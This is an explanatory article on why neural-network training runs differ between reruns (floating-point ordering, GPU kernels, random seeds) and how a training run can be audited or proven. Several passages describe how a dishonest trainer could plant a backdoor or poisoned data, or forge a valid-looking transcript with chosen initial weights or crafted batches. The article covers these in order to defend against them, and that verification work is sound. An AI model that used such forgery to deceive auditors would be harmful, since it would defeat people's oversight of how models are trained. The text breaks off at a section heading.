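# Non-determinism in neural network training and how to prove or audit a training run

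## What a training proof checks, and why it needs a repeatable run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from data. The finished model is a file of these weights, and nobody can tell from the file which data was used, how long training ran, or whether someone secretly added a few examples. A training proof, or training audit, is an attempt to answer such questions. The party that trained the model (the trainer) claims that stated data, code and settings produced the weights, and another party (the auditor) checks the claim.

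The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it and compare the final weights. By default the weights differ even when everybody is honest, because training uses randomness by design and the hardware adds small, unintended rounding differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of a proof that somebody did the work of training a model, borrowing from older research on checking outsourced computation. It had to work around these differences between runs, and so has nearly all later work.

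### One step of training

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The trainer draws a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), computes how wrong the network is on them (the loss), works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia and colleagues write the step as

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}$$

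where $W_i$ stands for the weights after step $i$, $\hat{L}$ for the average loss on the minibatch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A run of ten passes through a dataset, with a thousand minibatches in each pass, repeats this ten thousand times.

The equation leaves out something that an auditor needs. Popular variants of SGD such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each update. These averages are the optimizer state, and for Adam they take up twice as much room as the weights, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, point out. Someone who holds the weights from step 5,000 but not the optimizer state cannot compute step 5,001. So the thing that moves forward during training is a state $S$ that contains both, and one step is a transition from one state to the next:

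$$S(t+1) = U\big(S(t),\ b(t),\ r(t),\ h\big)$$

Here $b(t)$ is the minibatch, $r(t)$ is any random values the step uses (for example, to choose which parts of the network dropout temporarily switches off), and $h$ is the settings, such as the learning rate and the architecture. $U$ covers the whole step: the forward pass that computes the loss, the backward pass that computes the gradient, and the update. Arun and colleagues treat training as a state machine in just this way, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses nearly the same function.

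If $U$ always gives the same output for the same inputs, the starting state and the list of inputs determine every later state. The claim "this data and these settings produced these weights" then means that starting at $S(0)$ and applying $U$ $T$ times with the stated inputs gives the weights in the file. Liu and Sharma count the invalid transitions in a record, which are the steps where the recorded next state differs from the declared function's output. An honest run has none. The record, called the transcript, contains saved copies of the state (checkpoints), the data order, the settings and the seeds.

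### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

The most ordinary reason to doubt a training run is that a client has paid someone else to do it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that hires a company to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to its teaching material. The company could add examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that certain prompts set off), or save money by stopping early. In their scheme, the client brings in an auditor to repeat the training, and a judge who can run perhaps one epoch of it decides between the company and the auditor. The judge can also penalise the auditor for a false alarm.

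An owner may want to prove where a model came from. If a thief copies the weights, both parties hold identical files, but only the real trainer should be able to produce the sequence of training steps that led to those weights.

Verifying a training run is hardest for regulators and rival states. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) argues that an auditor who knows the training data can target an examination much better, for instance at a model whose data included material on writing cyber-exploits. But a developer can falsify a self-reported data list, and countries that build militarily significant systems have little reason to trust each other's lists. Developers and countries may also refuse to hand over the evidence. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, a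 trainer would not want to reveal its data, weights and settings to the party checking them.

Scientific readers have started to ask for the same thing. Liu and Sharma want authors to certify their training runs so that reviewers don't have to repeat them. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model whose individual training steps anyone can recompute.

The right standard for a training proof depends on who is asking for it. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as a success only if it takes less computation than the original training. That is sensible for ownership disputes, since a thief who must do as much computation as the original training has gained little by stealing, but it is a poor standard for a treaty. A laboratory might be willing to train twice to hide its use of a forbidden dataset, so Choi and colleagues demand protection against every computationally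 feasible cheat, even one that takes more computation than the training itself.

All of them can choose from the same basic methods. The auditor can rerun the training, or sampled pieces of it, and compare the results with the transcript. If two parties have both run the job and disagree, they can narrow their dispute to a single step, which a referee with little computing power then recomputes. Or the trainer can attach a cryptographic proof that the auditor verifies without rerunning anything. Routine full reruns are not feasible because, as Choi and colleagues note, a government that relied on them would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

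### Completeness and soundness

A check on a training run needs completeness, meaning that an honest run passes, and soundness, meaning that a false claim fails except with small probability. The definition by Choi and colleagues requires the auditor to accept a true transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject any feasible forgery with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where both deltas are far below one half.

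An auditor can achieve perfect completeness by accepting every run, or perfect soundness by rejecting every run. The difficulty is achieving both. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stricter check catches more attackers but also rejects more honest work. Its system, tested on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the architecture. Whether 4.4% is tolerable depends on what happens after a rejection. A scientist can resubmit, but a company might be sanctioned for breaking a treaty.

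Liu and Sharma prove a result that looks much stronger, in which the verifier accepts a valid record with probability exactly 1. The proof assumes that $U$ is a function, so that when the verifier replays a recorded step, the replay agrees with the record. Without that assumption, the proof no longer guarantees that the verifier accepts a valid record with probability 1.

Soundness also has limits. An auditor who checks only a sample will almost certainly fail to notice if the dataset differs from the declared one in a handful of examples. Choi and colleagues concede that any efficient method has this weakness, and they concentrate on cheats that affect a substantial fraction of the data.

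### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Checkpoints of large models can take up many gigabytes, so the trainer and auditor exchange hashes to avoid sending the full files back and forth. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

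A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. A trainer can publish the hash of a checkpoint without revealing the weights, but cannot swap in a different checkpoint later, because the new file would not match the hash. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits first, and the verifier then picks which pieces to recompute, using randomness that did not exist at the time of the commitment. This order matters because a trainer who knew the selection beforehand could do those pieces honestly and fake the rest.

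A long run has thousands of checkpoints, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them at once. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. To prove that a checkpoint was in the tree, the trainer reveals it and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. With 1,024 checkpoints, the trainer reveals ten neighbouring hashes. Two parties who have each trained the model can compare roots, and if the roots match, so do all their checkpoints.

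Trainers commit to more than checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a scheme built on cryptographic proofs, publishes a commitment to the dataset, hashes of the initial weights, the run's manifest and the final weights, and a seed for the public part of the data sampling. These items closely match the terms of the transition formula. Hashing does not take especially long. Arun and colleagues timed it at about 2.5 seconds for the weights and optimizer state of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and around 15 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter one, on a single computer with an Apple M3 chip. Hashing after every step would add up, so they save and hash checkpoints only at intervals.

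The weakness of these checks is that comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ, not by how much. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, give an example of the smallest possible change to a 32-bit weight, a one-bit difference that turns −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. If a checkpoint changes by that one bit, about half the bits of its SHA-256 hash flip, just as they would if somebody had replaced the entire model, and the root of the Merkle tree changes too. From the hashes alone, an auditor can't tell a harmless rounding difference from a poisoned dataset.

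A one-bit difference can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice with identical random choices, except that one first-layer weight differed by one bit. After three epochs, one copy scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end they were about equally accurate, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but they were different networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) likewise found that perturbing as little as one weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. An honest auditor can therefore end up with a good model that does not usefully match the trainer's.

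### Random choices and numerical noise

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the randomness built into the training algorithm from the noise that the tools introduce. The two have very different consequences for an audit, but people often confuse them when they say that training is random and therefore cannot be repeated.

The training algorithm uses random choices to set the initial weights, order the data, alter the examples (by cropping an image, for instance), and apply dropout. A pseudorandom generator produces these choices from a starting number, the seed. Once the trainer records the seed and the generator, the choices are ordinary inputs, the $b(t)$ and $r(t)$ of the formula, and an auditor can reuse them. Donaghy and colleagues define the whole stream of training data as a function of the seed and the list of source files, so one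 consumer-grade machine can reconstruct the batches that a cluster used.

Training runs that make the same random choices can still differ because of numerical noise. Computers round after nearly every addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and that order can vary with the scheduling and the type of chip. Setting a seed does not control this variation. Summers and Dinneen observe that users can turn off the nondeterminism in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, with some loss of speed, but cannot seed it.

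Kwok and colleagues represent both kinds of non-determinism with a single variable, which they hold fixed. This is fine for studying how training behaves, but it hides the difficulty for an audit. A trainer can hand over the seed, which is one number, but an ordinary training log doesn't record the order in which thousands of parallel threads finished their sums.

The confusion also appears in the literature. Nguyen and colleagues start from the premise that two honest runs never produce the same weights, so recomputation cannot serve as a check. They reason that runs from different random initializations end with different, equally valid weights. That is true, but it prevents recomputation only if nobody recorded the initialization. When they re-execute short segments of a run from a committed checkpoint with a committed batch order, they only have to deal with floating-point differences.

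Recorded random choices don't harm completeness, but they threaten soundness because somebody picked them. Choi and colleagues describe a trainer who wants to pass off weights that came from a forbidden dataset. The trainer can choose "random" initial weights that are already close to the target, and statistical tests for randomness are loose enough to let this through. Or the trainer can construct batches whose gradients push the weights towards the target. Every later step may be genuine, so an auditor who reruns the transcript will reproduce it to the last bit and still be fooled, because the transcript is a valid path to those weights but not the one the trainer took. The remedy has to constrain who chooses the seed and when, since better arithmetic can't prevent this deception.

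Numerical noise makes honest parties disagree, though nobody chooses it and usually nobody gains by it. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings switched on, and the results still differed. They point out that an audit that compared hashes across such machines would always fail. *Hawkeye* (2026), which deals with reproducing GPU arithmetic on a CPU, also concludes that a mismatch does not show that anyone computed anything wrongly.

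An auditor can accept weights that are close enough instead of requiring identical bits. This improves completeness, because honest runs pass again, at least over short stretches. But it weakens soundness, because the auditor also accepts any dishonest run whose weights fall within the permitted distance, and a cheater can deliberately produce such weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite several published forgeries against schemes that compare weights approximately.

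If the computation repeats exactly, the trade-off disappears. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on verifying a finished model's outputs rather than its training, calls a plain equality check both sound and complete under determinism. The same logic applies to a training step, with two reservations. First, the check is complete only for an auditor who reproduces the original setup. The paper's own instructions require exact driver and software versions, and Donaghy and colleagues stress that a run can repeat perfectly on one GPU yet differ from an identical run on another GPU model. Second, the check is sound only about the computation and can't establish who chose the inputs.

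### The first decision

Anyone who sets up an audit must therefore decide what will count as agreement. An exact match gives the clearest answer but slows training. Donaghy and colleagues put the training time for bitwise agreement across different kinds of hardware at about five times that of optimized ordinary training, for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. A match within a tolerance lets the trainer keep fast, ordinary software, but someone must set the tolerance and defend it against people who will try to hide changes within it. The remaining option is a proof about the finished model that the auditor verifies without repeating the run. This suits a trainer who will not show data or weights to anyone, though Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a general cryptographic proof takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the original computation. The choice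 must be made before training starts, because a trainer cannot add missing seeds, checkpoints or a fixed order of summation to a finished run.

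## Where two runs of the same training job part ways

If a trainer and an auditor use the same data order, seed, initial weights and settings, but the hashes of their final weights differ, then some operation in the run received the same inputs on both sides and returned different bits. Zhuang and colleagues trace all the noise that software and hardware introduce during training to the order in which a machine adds floating-point numbers. Diagnosing a mismatch therefore means finding which sum was computed in a different order, and why.

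### Three numbers, two answers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. It has a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ that sets the scale, and a mantissa $m$ that holds the digits:

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}} \times 1.m$$

The bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. The more mantissa bits a format has, the closer together its numbers lie. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits, FP16 has 10, and BF16, which covers the same range as FP32 with half as many bits in total, has 7. In FP16, the numbers between 32,768 and 65,536 are 32 apart, and the largest finite value is 65,504.

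To add two such numbers, a computer shifts them to a common exponent, adds the mantissas, and rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the outcome of this exactly, so a single addition always gives the same bits. With three numbers there is a choice of which two to add first. *Hawkeye* gives an FP16 example:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

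$$65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 65504 - 65504 = 0$$

In the second line, −65504 + 1 should be −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that number. The nearest one it can represent is −65504, so the 1 is lost in rounding. Both answers obey the standard. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of a sum can change its result.

Adding in FP32 and rounding the result to FP16 often removes the differences caused by the order of addition, but not always. Srivastava and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders and get two different FP32 results, which round to the same FP16 number. They then add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding from left to right gives about 23.3828144 in FP32, while adding the 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125. These are neighbouring FP32 values, but the second is exactly halfway between two FP16 numbers. The first rounds up to 23.390625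 and the second rounds down to 23.375, which makes the difference about 8,000 times larger. Such cases are rare for any one sum, but a training step computes many millions of sums, some with thousands of terms.

### What changes the order

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. The split depends on the kernel (the GPU program that carries out one operation), the shape of the data and the chip. The quickest way to narrow down the cause of a mismatch is to check what differed between the two runs.

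| What differed | Likely causes | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same machine, same software) | Atomic additions; partial sums combined in order of arrival; kernels selected by timing | Run one training step twice |
| Software version, batch size or number of GPUs | A different kernel; a different split of the same sum; a different order of addition across GPUs | Restore the original version or layout, one item at a time |
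| Type of chip | Core counts, cache sizes, the arithmetic inside matrix units | Repeat the step on the original type of chip |

A fault that shows up between reruns on one machine will also show up when the software or the chip changes. Testing in the order of the table is therefore useful, because an engineer who starts by comparing two chips may blame the hardware when the cause is a kernel that gives different results between runs on the same chip.

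### Reruns on one machine

Atomic additions are the classic cause. When several threads contribute to the same total, the kernel can let each thread add its part to a shared memory cell as soon as it finishes. "Atomic" means that the hardware guarantees no contribution gets lost, but it doesn't guarantee the order in which they arrive. If a word occurs forty times in a minibatch, the backward pass adds forty contributions to the gradient of that word's vector, and their order depends on small delays. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the time a thread waits for its data depends on where the data sits in memory, and that this affects which group of threads runs next.

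Split reductions can also make two runs differ. A reduction combines many numbers into one, and a kernel often splits a long one into pieces, sums each piece, and then adds the partial sums. Adding the partial sums in a fixed order gives the same result on every run, but adding them in the order they finish can change it. Some libraries also time several kernels when a job starts and keep the fastest, so two runs may use different kernels when the speeds are close.

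The amount of noise differs by chip. Zhuang and colleagues compared three GPU models on one image task, and the V100 gave the largest differences between reruns with a fixed seed. It also has the most cores (5,120, against 3,584 and 3,072), and they suggest that more parallelism means more noise. Three GPUs from different generations are weak evidence for that. Their result for Google's TPU is clearer. The TPU runs a single-threaded, deterministic program, and its accuracy did not vary between runs with a fixed seed.

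In 2026, two teams found faults of this kind in a default setting of widely used software. Both cases involved cuDNN's implementation of attention, the operation with which a language model relates each piece of text to earlier ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, were testing a memory-saving scheme for language models on Nvidia's GH200 chip. When they repeated the same BF16 computation within one process, only 30% of the positions in the text matched bit for bit. On average, the noise was about two thirds as large as the effect of switching from BF16 to FP32. They used PyTorch, and its deterministic mode, which is meant to prevent such variation, did not help. They traced the fault to cuDNN's attention kernel. With that kernel disabled, 100% of positions matched, even between separate machines, and the model ran no slower. They claim this only for the GH200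 systems they tested.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on an H100. The team gave the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B a single prompt, ran it alone, and always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Three runs with ordinary batching software produced three different texts. In one comparison, the runs diverged at the 280th token, where one candidate's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and a different token ranked first. All reruns matched to the last bit once the team disabled both cuDNN attention and TF32, a mode that speeds up matrix multiplication by shortening the mantissas of FP32 inputs. Because they disabled both at once, the test isolates the cause less cleanly than the GH200 experiment does. A profiler confirmed that the cuDNN kernel was running when the outputs diverged, but the team do not claim to know which operation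 inside it was responsible.

Both findings concern inference, which means running a finished model. Training also runs attention in its forward pass, so a non-deterministic attention kernel would affect it too. The backward pass uses its own kernels, which neither team tested. Anyone who trains on these chips has good reason to run the test, since the deterministic switch is not proof that a run will repeat.

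### Changes of software, batch size and layout

A run that repeats exactly on one machine can still change after a software update, because the new version may contain a different kernel for the same operation. Libraries also select kernels by the shape of the data, since a kernel that is fast for a tall, narrow matrix may be slow for a square one. The kernels chosen for the two shapes split their sums differently.

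This makes results depend on batch size even where the mathematics does not. Qi and colleagues put a fixed prompt into a batch and changed only the other prompts. Over 1,316 test conditions on single GPUs, 52.59% of pairs of runs gave the same text for the fixed prompt. When they split a smaller model across two GPUs, agreement was 100% for a prompt on its own and fell to 72.4%, 43.6% and 21.8% in batches of two, four and eight. Lu and colleagues compared processing tokens one at a time with processing them in blocks, which should give the same result in exact arithmetic. In BF16, the texts agreed in 20 of 32 cases. For another model, a similar check failed in all 16 cases in BF16 and passed in all 16 in FP32, which suggests the failures came from rounding rather than a programming error.

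In a training audit, the transcript specifies which examples belong to each minibatch, so other users' requests can't change the batch as they can on a shared inference server. But the transcript may not record how the trainer divided the work. If a minibatch has 1,024 examples, a trainer with 64 GPUs gives 16 to each, while an auditor with 8 GPUs gives 128 to each, or feeds them through in several smaller groups. The average gradient is mathematically the same, but the computed values can differ because the matrices have different shapes, the library may select different kernels, and the partial gradients are summed in different groups.

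GPUs that train together must also add up their gradients over a network. With four GPUs, one method passes a running total around a ring and computes $((g_1+g_2)+g_3)+g_4$, while another adds in a tree and computes $(g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)$. Qi and colleagues note that NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, chooses among such methods based on the shape of the data and how the GPUs are connected. Changing the number of GPUs or how they are wired can therefore change the gradient. Zhuang and colleagues left distributed training out of their study, so their figures do not include this source of noise.

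Even the order of examples inside a minibatch can change the trained model. Zhuang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on TPUs with everything fixed except the data order. In one setting they put all 50,000 training images into a single batch, so every model saw the same images at every step and, mathematically, the order could make no difference. The trained models still differed in some of their predictions, because the TPU added up the same gradients in a different order. For an exact rerun, a transcript therefore needs to record the position of each example in its minibatch as well as which examples the minibatch contains.

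### Differences between chip types

If two machines with the same software and layout each get the same result every time, but their results differ, the chip is the most likely cause. Donaghy and colleagues would call such a computation deterministic but not reproducible.

Chips differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides a matrix multiplication differently to keep each chip busy, as Srivastava and colleagues explain. Cache sizes also differ, with 40 megabytes of L2 cache on the A100 and 50 on the H100, which changes how long threads wait and therefore their order. Modern GPUs contain matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and the manufacturer does not fully document the order in which these units add. In an example from *Hawkeye*, the product of the same two four-number vectors is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The paper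 found that the matrix units of these two chip families have the same structure, so the example does not show which part of the system caused the difference.

### How one bit grows

A difference in the last digit of one weight would hardly matter if it stayed that small. To see why it often grows, take two copies of a network with weights $W$ and $W+\delta$, and let both take a step of SGD on the same minibatch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

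$$\delta_i = \delta_{i-1} - \eta\left[\nabla \hat{L}(W_{i-1}+\delta_{i-1}) - \nabla \hat{L}(W_{i-1})\right] \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{i-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, one step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the loss curves gently upwards like a bowl ($\lambda$ between 0 and $2/\eta$), the two copies move closer together. If it curves downwards like the top of a hill, they slide off in different directions. They also separate when the curvature is so steep that each step overshoots. A difference that grows by 5% per step is over two million times as large after 300 steps, and numerical noise adds new differences all the time.

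Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by one bit in a linear classifier, whose loss is convex. The changed copy stayed extremely close to the original throughout training, and the final models agreed on every test image. When they added a single hidden layer, the variation in the final loss rose by a factor of more than 10,000.

The two copies of the deeper image classifier that began one bit apart differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and more than ten after three, which is only about 300 steps with batches of 512 images. Two runs of a language model can diverge sooner. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the losses of two post-training runs with the same base model and seed matched for two steps and differed from the third step onward. The weights may have differed even earlier, since two slightly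 different networks can have the same loss.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether late differences matter as much as early ones. Kwok and colleagues find that the effect of a small disturbance shrinks rapidly as training goes on. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), which repeats some of Summers and Dinneen's experiments, also found that the earlier one nudges a weight, the more predictions change. But when Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them vary, the final accuracies varied almost as much as if the models had differed from the start.

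These results are compatible. A single small change late in training has little time to grow and may occur in a bowl-shaped region of the loss surface. Summers and Dinneen kept the variation on from epoch 50 to the end, which disturbed their models repeatedly for 450 epochs. Numerical noise is also repeated, since it enters at every step. An auditor who reruns a short stretch from a late checkpoint can expect a smaller gap than one who starts from the initial weights, but shouldn't expect the noise to die out over a long run.

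### How different the finished models are

The two standard studies of this question date from 2021. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 models, varying only that source. They later did the same with the one-bit change.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
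|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN noise only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The rows are almost the same. Choosing new initial weights changes the outcome about as much as flipping one bit does, and all the sources combined change it no more than any one alone. In one test, the cuDNN noise in a single operation was 0.003% of the output. The size of the first difference barely matters here, because any change to the weights sets off the same growth in the difference between runs.

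Average accuracy hides most of the effect. All these models get about 90% of the test images right, and their scores vary by a fraction of a percentage point, yet any two give different labels to more than a tenth of the images. Up to half of each model's mistakes are on images the other gets right. The pattern also held for a small recurrent language model. Two copies whose initial weights differed by one bit disagreed on 17.7% of predictions, compared with 17.3% for copies with unrelated initial weights. The effect was weaker on the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, with 0.30% disagreement after a one-bit change and 0.54% with unrelated initial weights.

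*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* shows that three sources of randomness (initial weights, data order and augmentation) become interchangeable only once the differences between runs have had time to grow. After a single epoch, varying one source gave 25 to 40% less variation in accuracy than varying all three together. After full training, varying one gave as much variation as varying all three. The paper also shows that runs that score differently on a particular test set differ very little in their accuracy on the wider population the test images came from, so a slightly higher score is mostly luck with that set.

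In a study first posted in June 2021, Zhuang and colleagues compared chips as well as sources of noise. They trained most of their models ten times in each of three settings: with everything free to vary, with only the random choices varying, and with only the numerical noise varying. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset, mean accuracy was between 76.58% and 76.61% in all three settings. Two runs that differed only through numerical noise disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, compared with 14.89% for runs that differed only in their random choices. Fixing the seed, the usual way to try to make an experiment repeatable, therefore removed almost none of the disagreement.

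Results also vary more between runs for some groups than for others. On a set of celebrity photographs, with both kinds of randomness present, accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as overall accuracy. The rate of missed positives for men varied up to 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Men with the target attribute made up only 0.8% of the training examples, so the model had few cases from which to learn a stable rule. Network design also affects how much results vary. Adding batch normalization, which rescales values between layers, cut the standard deviation of a small network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

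These results mean that an auditor should treat equal accuracy as very weak evidence that two runs are the same, since runs with the same benchmark score may have quite different weights and make different mistakes. The models tested were small image and language models, so the percentages should not be carried over to a modern language model, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

### Finding the first difference

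The final weights are a poor place to look for the cause, because everything after the first difference will also differ. The engineer should compare hashes of the full training state to find the earliest step at which the two runs differ, then load the last state that matches in both. This narrows the search to one training step.

Lu and colleagues recommend matching the model, inputs, initialization and software versions first, and then checking that one device repeats itself before comparing anything else. For training, the inputs to check are the weights, the optimizer state, the examples in their exact order, the settings and the state of the random number generator. If a hash differs here, the cause is a missing or wrong record and not numerical noise. If all of them match, the engineer runs the step twice on one machine and hashes the raw bytes of each tensor (an array of numbers)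 in the order in which the computation produces it:

1. the output of each layer in the forward pass, and then the loss;
2. the gradients in the backward pass, starting from the last layer;
3. the gradients after the GPUs have added them together;
4. the new optimizer state and the new weights.

The first hash that differs identifies the operation where the two runs diverged. Suppose the outputs of layers 1 to 11 match and the output of layer 12 does not. The engineer then hashes the tensors inside layer 12 and may find that the inputs to attention match but its output differs. If the whole forward pass matches and the first mismatch is a gradient, the fault is in a backward kernel. If each GPU's own gradients match but their sum differs, the fault is in the communication between GPUs.

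Comparing the bits of two runs reveals differences that visible results can hide. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and recorded the position where two answers first had different tokens. Before that position the answers looked identical, but the probabilities behind them could already differ. A training loss printed to four decimal places also hides early differences. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem in some tests by hashing the model's complete raw scores at every step.

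After finding an operation that seems to vary, the engineer should save its exact inputs and run it alone many times. A few matching reruns are weak evidence that it is deterministic, because if a fault appears in one run out of ten, ten reruns will miss it about 35% of the time. If the results vary, the engineer should swap or disable one kernel or setting at a time and test again. Lu and colleagues could identify the cuDNN attention kernel as the source because they had disabled only that kernel. If the operation varies only within the full step, its timing may depend on other work on the GPU, or the measurement may have changed its behavior. Copying out tensors makes the GPU wait and can prevent the software from merging several operations into one kernel. Comparing the final hash of the step with and without the extra measurements will show whether they alter the result.

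Once the step repeats reliably on one machine, the same comparison can be repeated with a different software version, then a different number of GPUs, and finally a different chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses a simple form of this test for hardware: each machine generates the same test inputs from a seed, runs the operation and hashes its own output, so nobody has to send large tensors between machines. Hashes don't show how large a difference is, so it helps to save the first pair of tensors that differ. Differences in the last bit of a few entries are typical of a changed order of addition, while large differences across a whole tensor usually mean that the two machines were running different computations.

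## Recording the random choices and deciding who makes them

Two training runs that make different random choices will end with different weights on any hardware, so an auditor has to rule this out before attributing a mismatch to rounding. That mostly means recording the choices. Setting one seed is usually not enough, because a training job usually contains several random number generators, and some of them give different numbers on a different machine. Even a complete record can't rule out that the trainer may have picked the choices to get a particular result.

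### What a run draws at random

Few runs make every choice in this list, but an auditor should ask about each of them.

| Random choice | What it decides | What the transcript needs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts | Seed, generator and formula, and a hash of the resulting weights |
| Shuffling (sampling without replacement) | The order of the examples, when each appears once per epoch | Seed and shuffling rule, or the full list of example numbers |
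| Sampling with replacement | Which examples each step uses, when some can appear several times and others never | The same, and the probability of drawing each example |
| Augmentation | How a step crops, flips or masks an example | Seed and rule for each example in each epoch |
| Dropout | Which values the network sets to zero | Seed and rule for each layer at each step |
| Stochastic rounding | Whether a value rounds up or down | Seed and rule for each rounded value |
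| Sampled text in reinforcement learning | What the model writes and then learns from | Prompts, seed, the text itself and its scores |

Stochastic rounding belongs in this list, although it looks like numerical noise. Some low-precision training randomly rounds each value up or down to a neighbouring representable number, with odds that depend on how close each neighbour is. A value 30% of the way from one representable number to the next rounds up 30% of the time. The program draws a random number from a generator for each of these decisions, so an auditor can replay them.

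A trainer can store either the outcomes of the random choices or the seed and the rule that produced them. Storing outcomes is practical for the data order, because a list of a billion example numbers, at eight bytes each, takes 8 GB, which is less than one checkpoint of a large model. It is much less practical for dropout. When Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2, each minibatch had 8 texts of 64 tokens. The network holds 768 values per token, so one dropout layer made 393,216 yes-or-no choices at every step. Stochastic rounding can need a random number for every weight at every step. The transcript therefore has to contain the seed and the rule for these choices, and they have to produce the same numbers on the auditor's machine.

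In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the answers are random choices as well as training data. The transcript should record both the text of the answers and the seed used to sample them. The text is needed because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and lead the auditor's copy of the model to a different answer. With the text and scores, an auditor can replay the weight updates, but this doesn't show that the model wrote the text. To check that, the auditor has to sample again with the recorded seed and tolerate some mismatches.

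### Generators with a running state

Most pseudorandom generators keep a running state, which starts from the seed, and compute each new state from the last. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Random Numbers*, write this as

$$s_{n+1} = f(s_n)$$

The program has to generate the first 999 numbers to reach the thousandth. The numbers a training step receives therefore depend on every earlier use of the generator. If an engineer adds a line that draws one random number at step 500, every later random choice from that generator changes. If the job crashes, the restarted run needs the generator's exact state as well as the weights and the optimizer state.

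A training run usually has more than one random number generator to save. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy. Programs can also create their own NumPy generators, which the global NumPy seed does not control. Data loading often runs in several parallel workers, each with its own generators.

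The number of workers can change the data order even when the seed stays the same. Take eight examples, numbered 1 to 8, a batch size of two, and the seed 7. A toy generator computes

$$s_{n+1} = (5s_n + 3) \bmod 16$$

where mod 16 means the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. A single worker gives these numbers to examples 1 to 8 in turn and sorts the examples by their numbers. Example 2 has the lowest number and example 6 the next lowest, so these two form the first batch.

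Now suppose two workers share the job. Worker A reads the odd examples and worker B the even ones. A starts from seed 7 and B from seed 8 so that they don't draw the same numbers. A draws 6, 1, 8 and 11, which puts its examples in the order 3, 1, 5, 7. B draws 11, 10, 5 and 12, which gives 6, 4, 2, 8. The workers take turns delivering a batch. Every step now has a different batch from before, and an odd example can never share a batch with an even one.

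A careless restart causes a different error. If the one-worker job stops after step 2 and restarts the generator from the seed, it delivers examples 2, 6, 1 and 3 again instead of moving on to the other four.

### Deriving each choice from its place in the run

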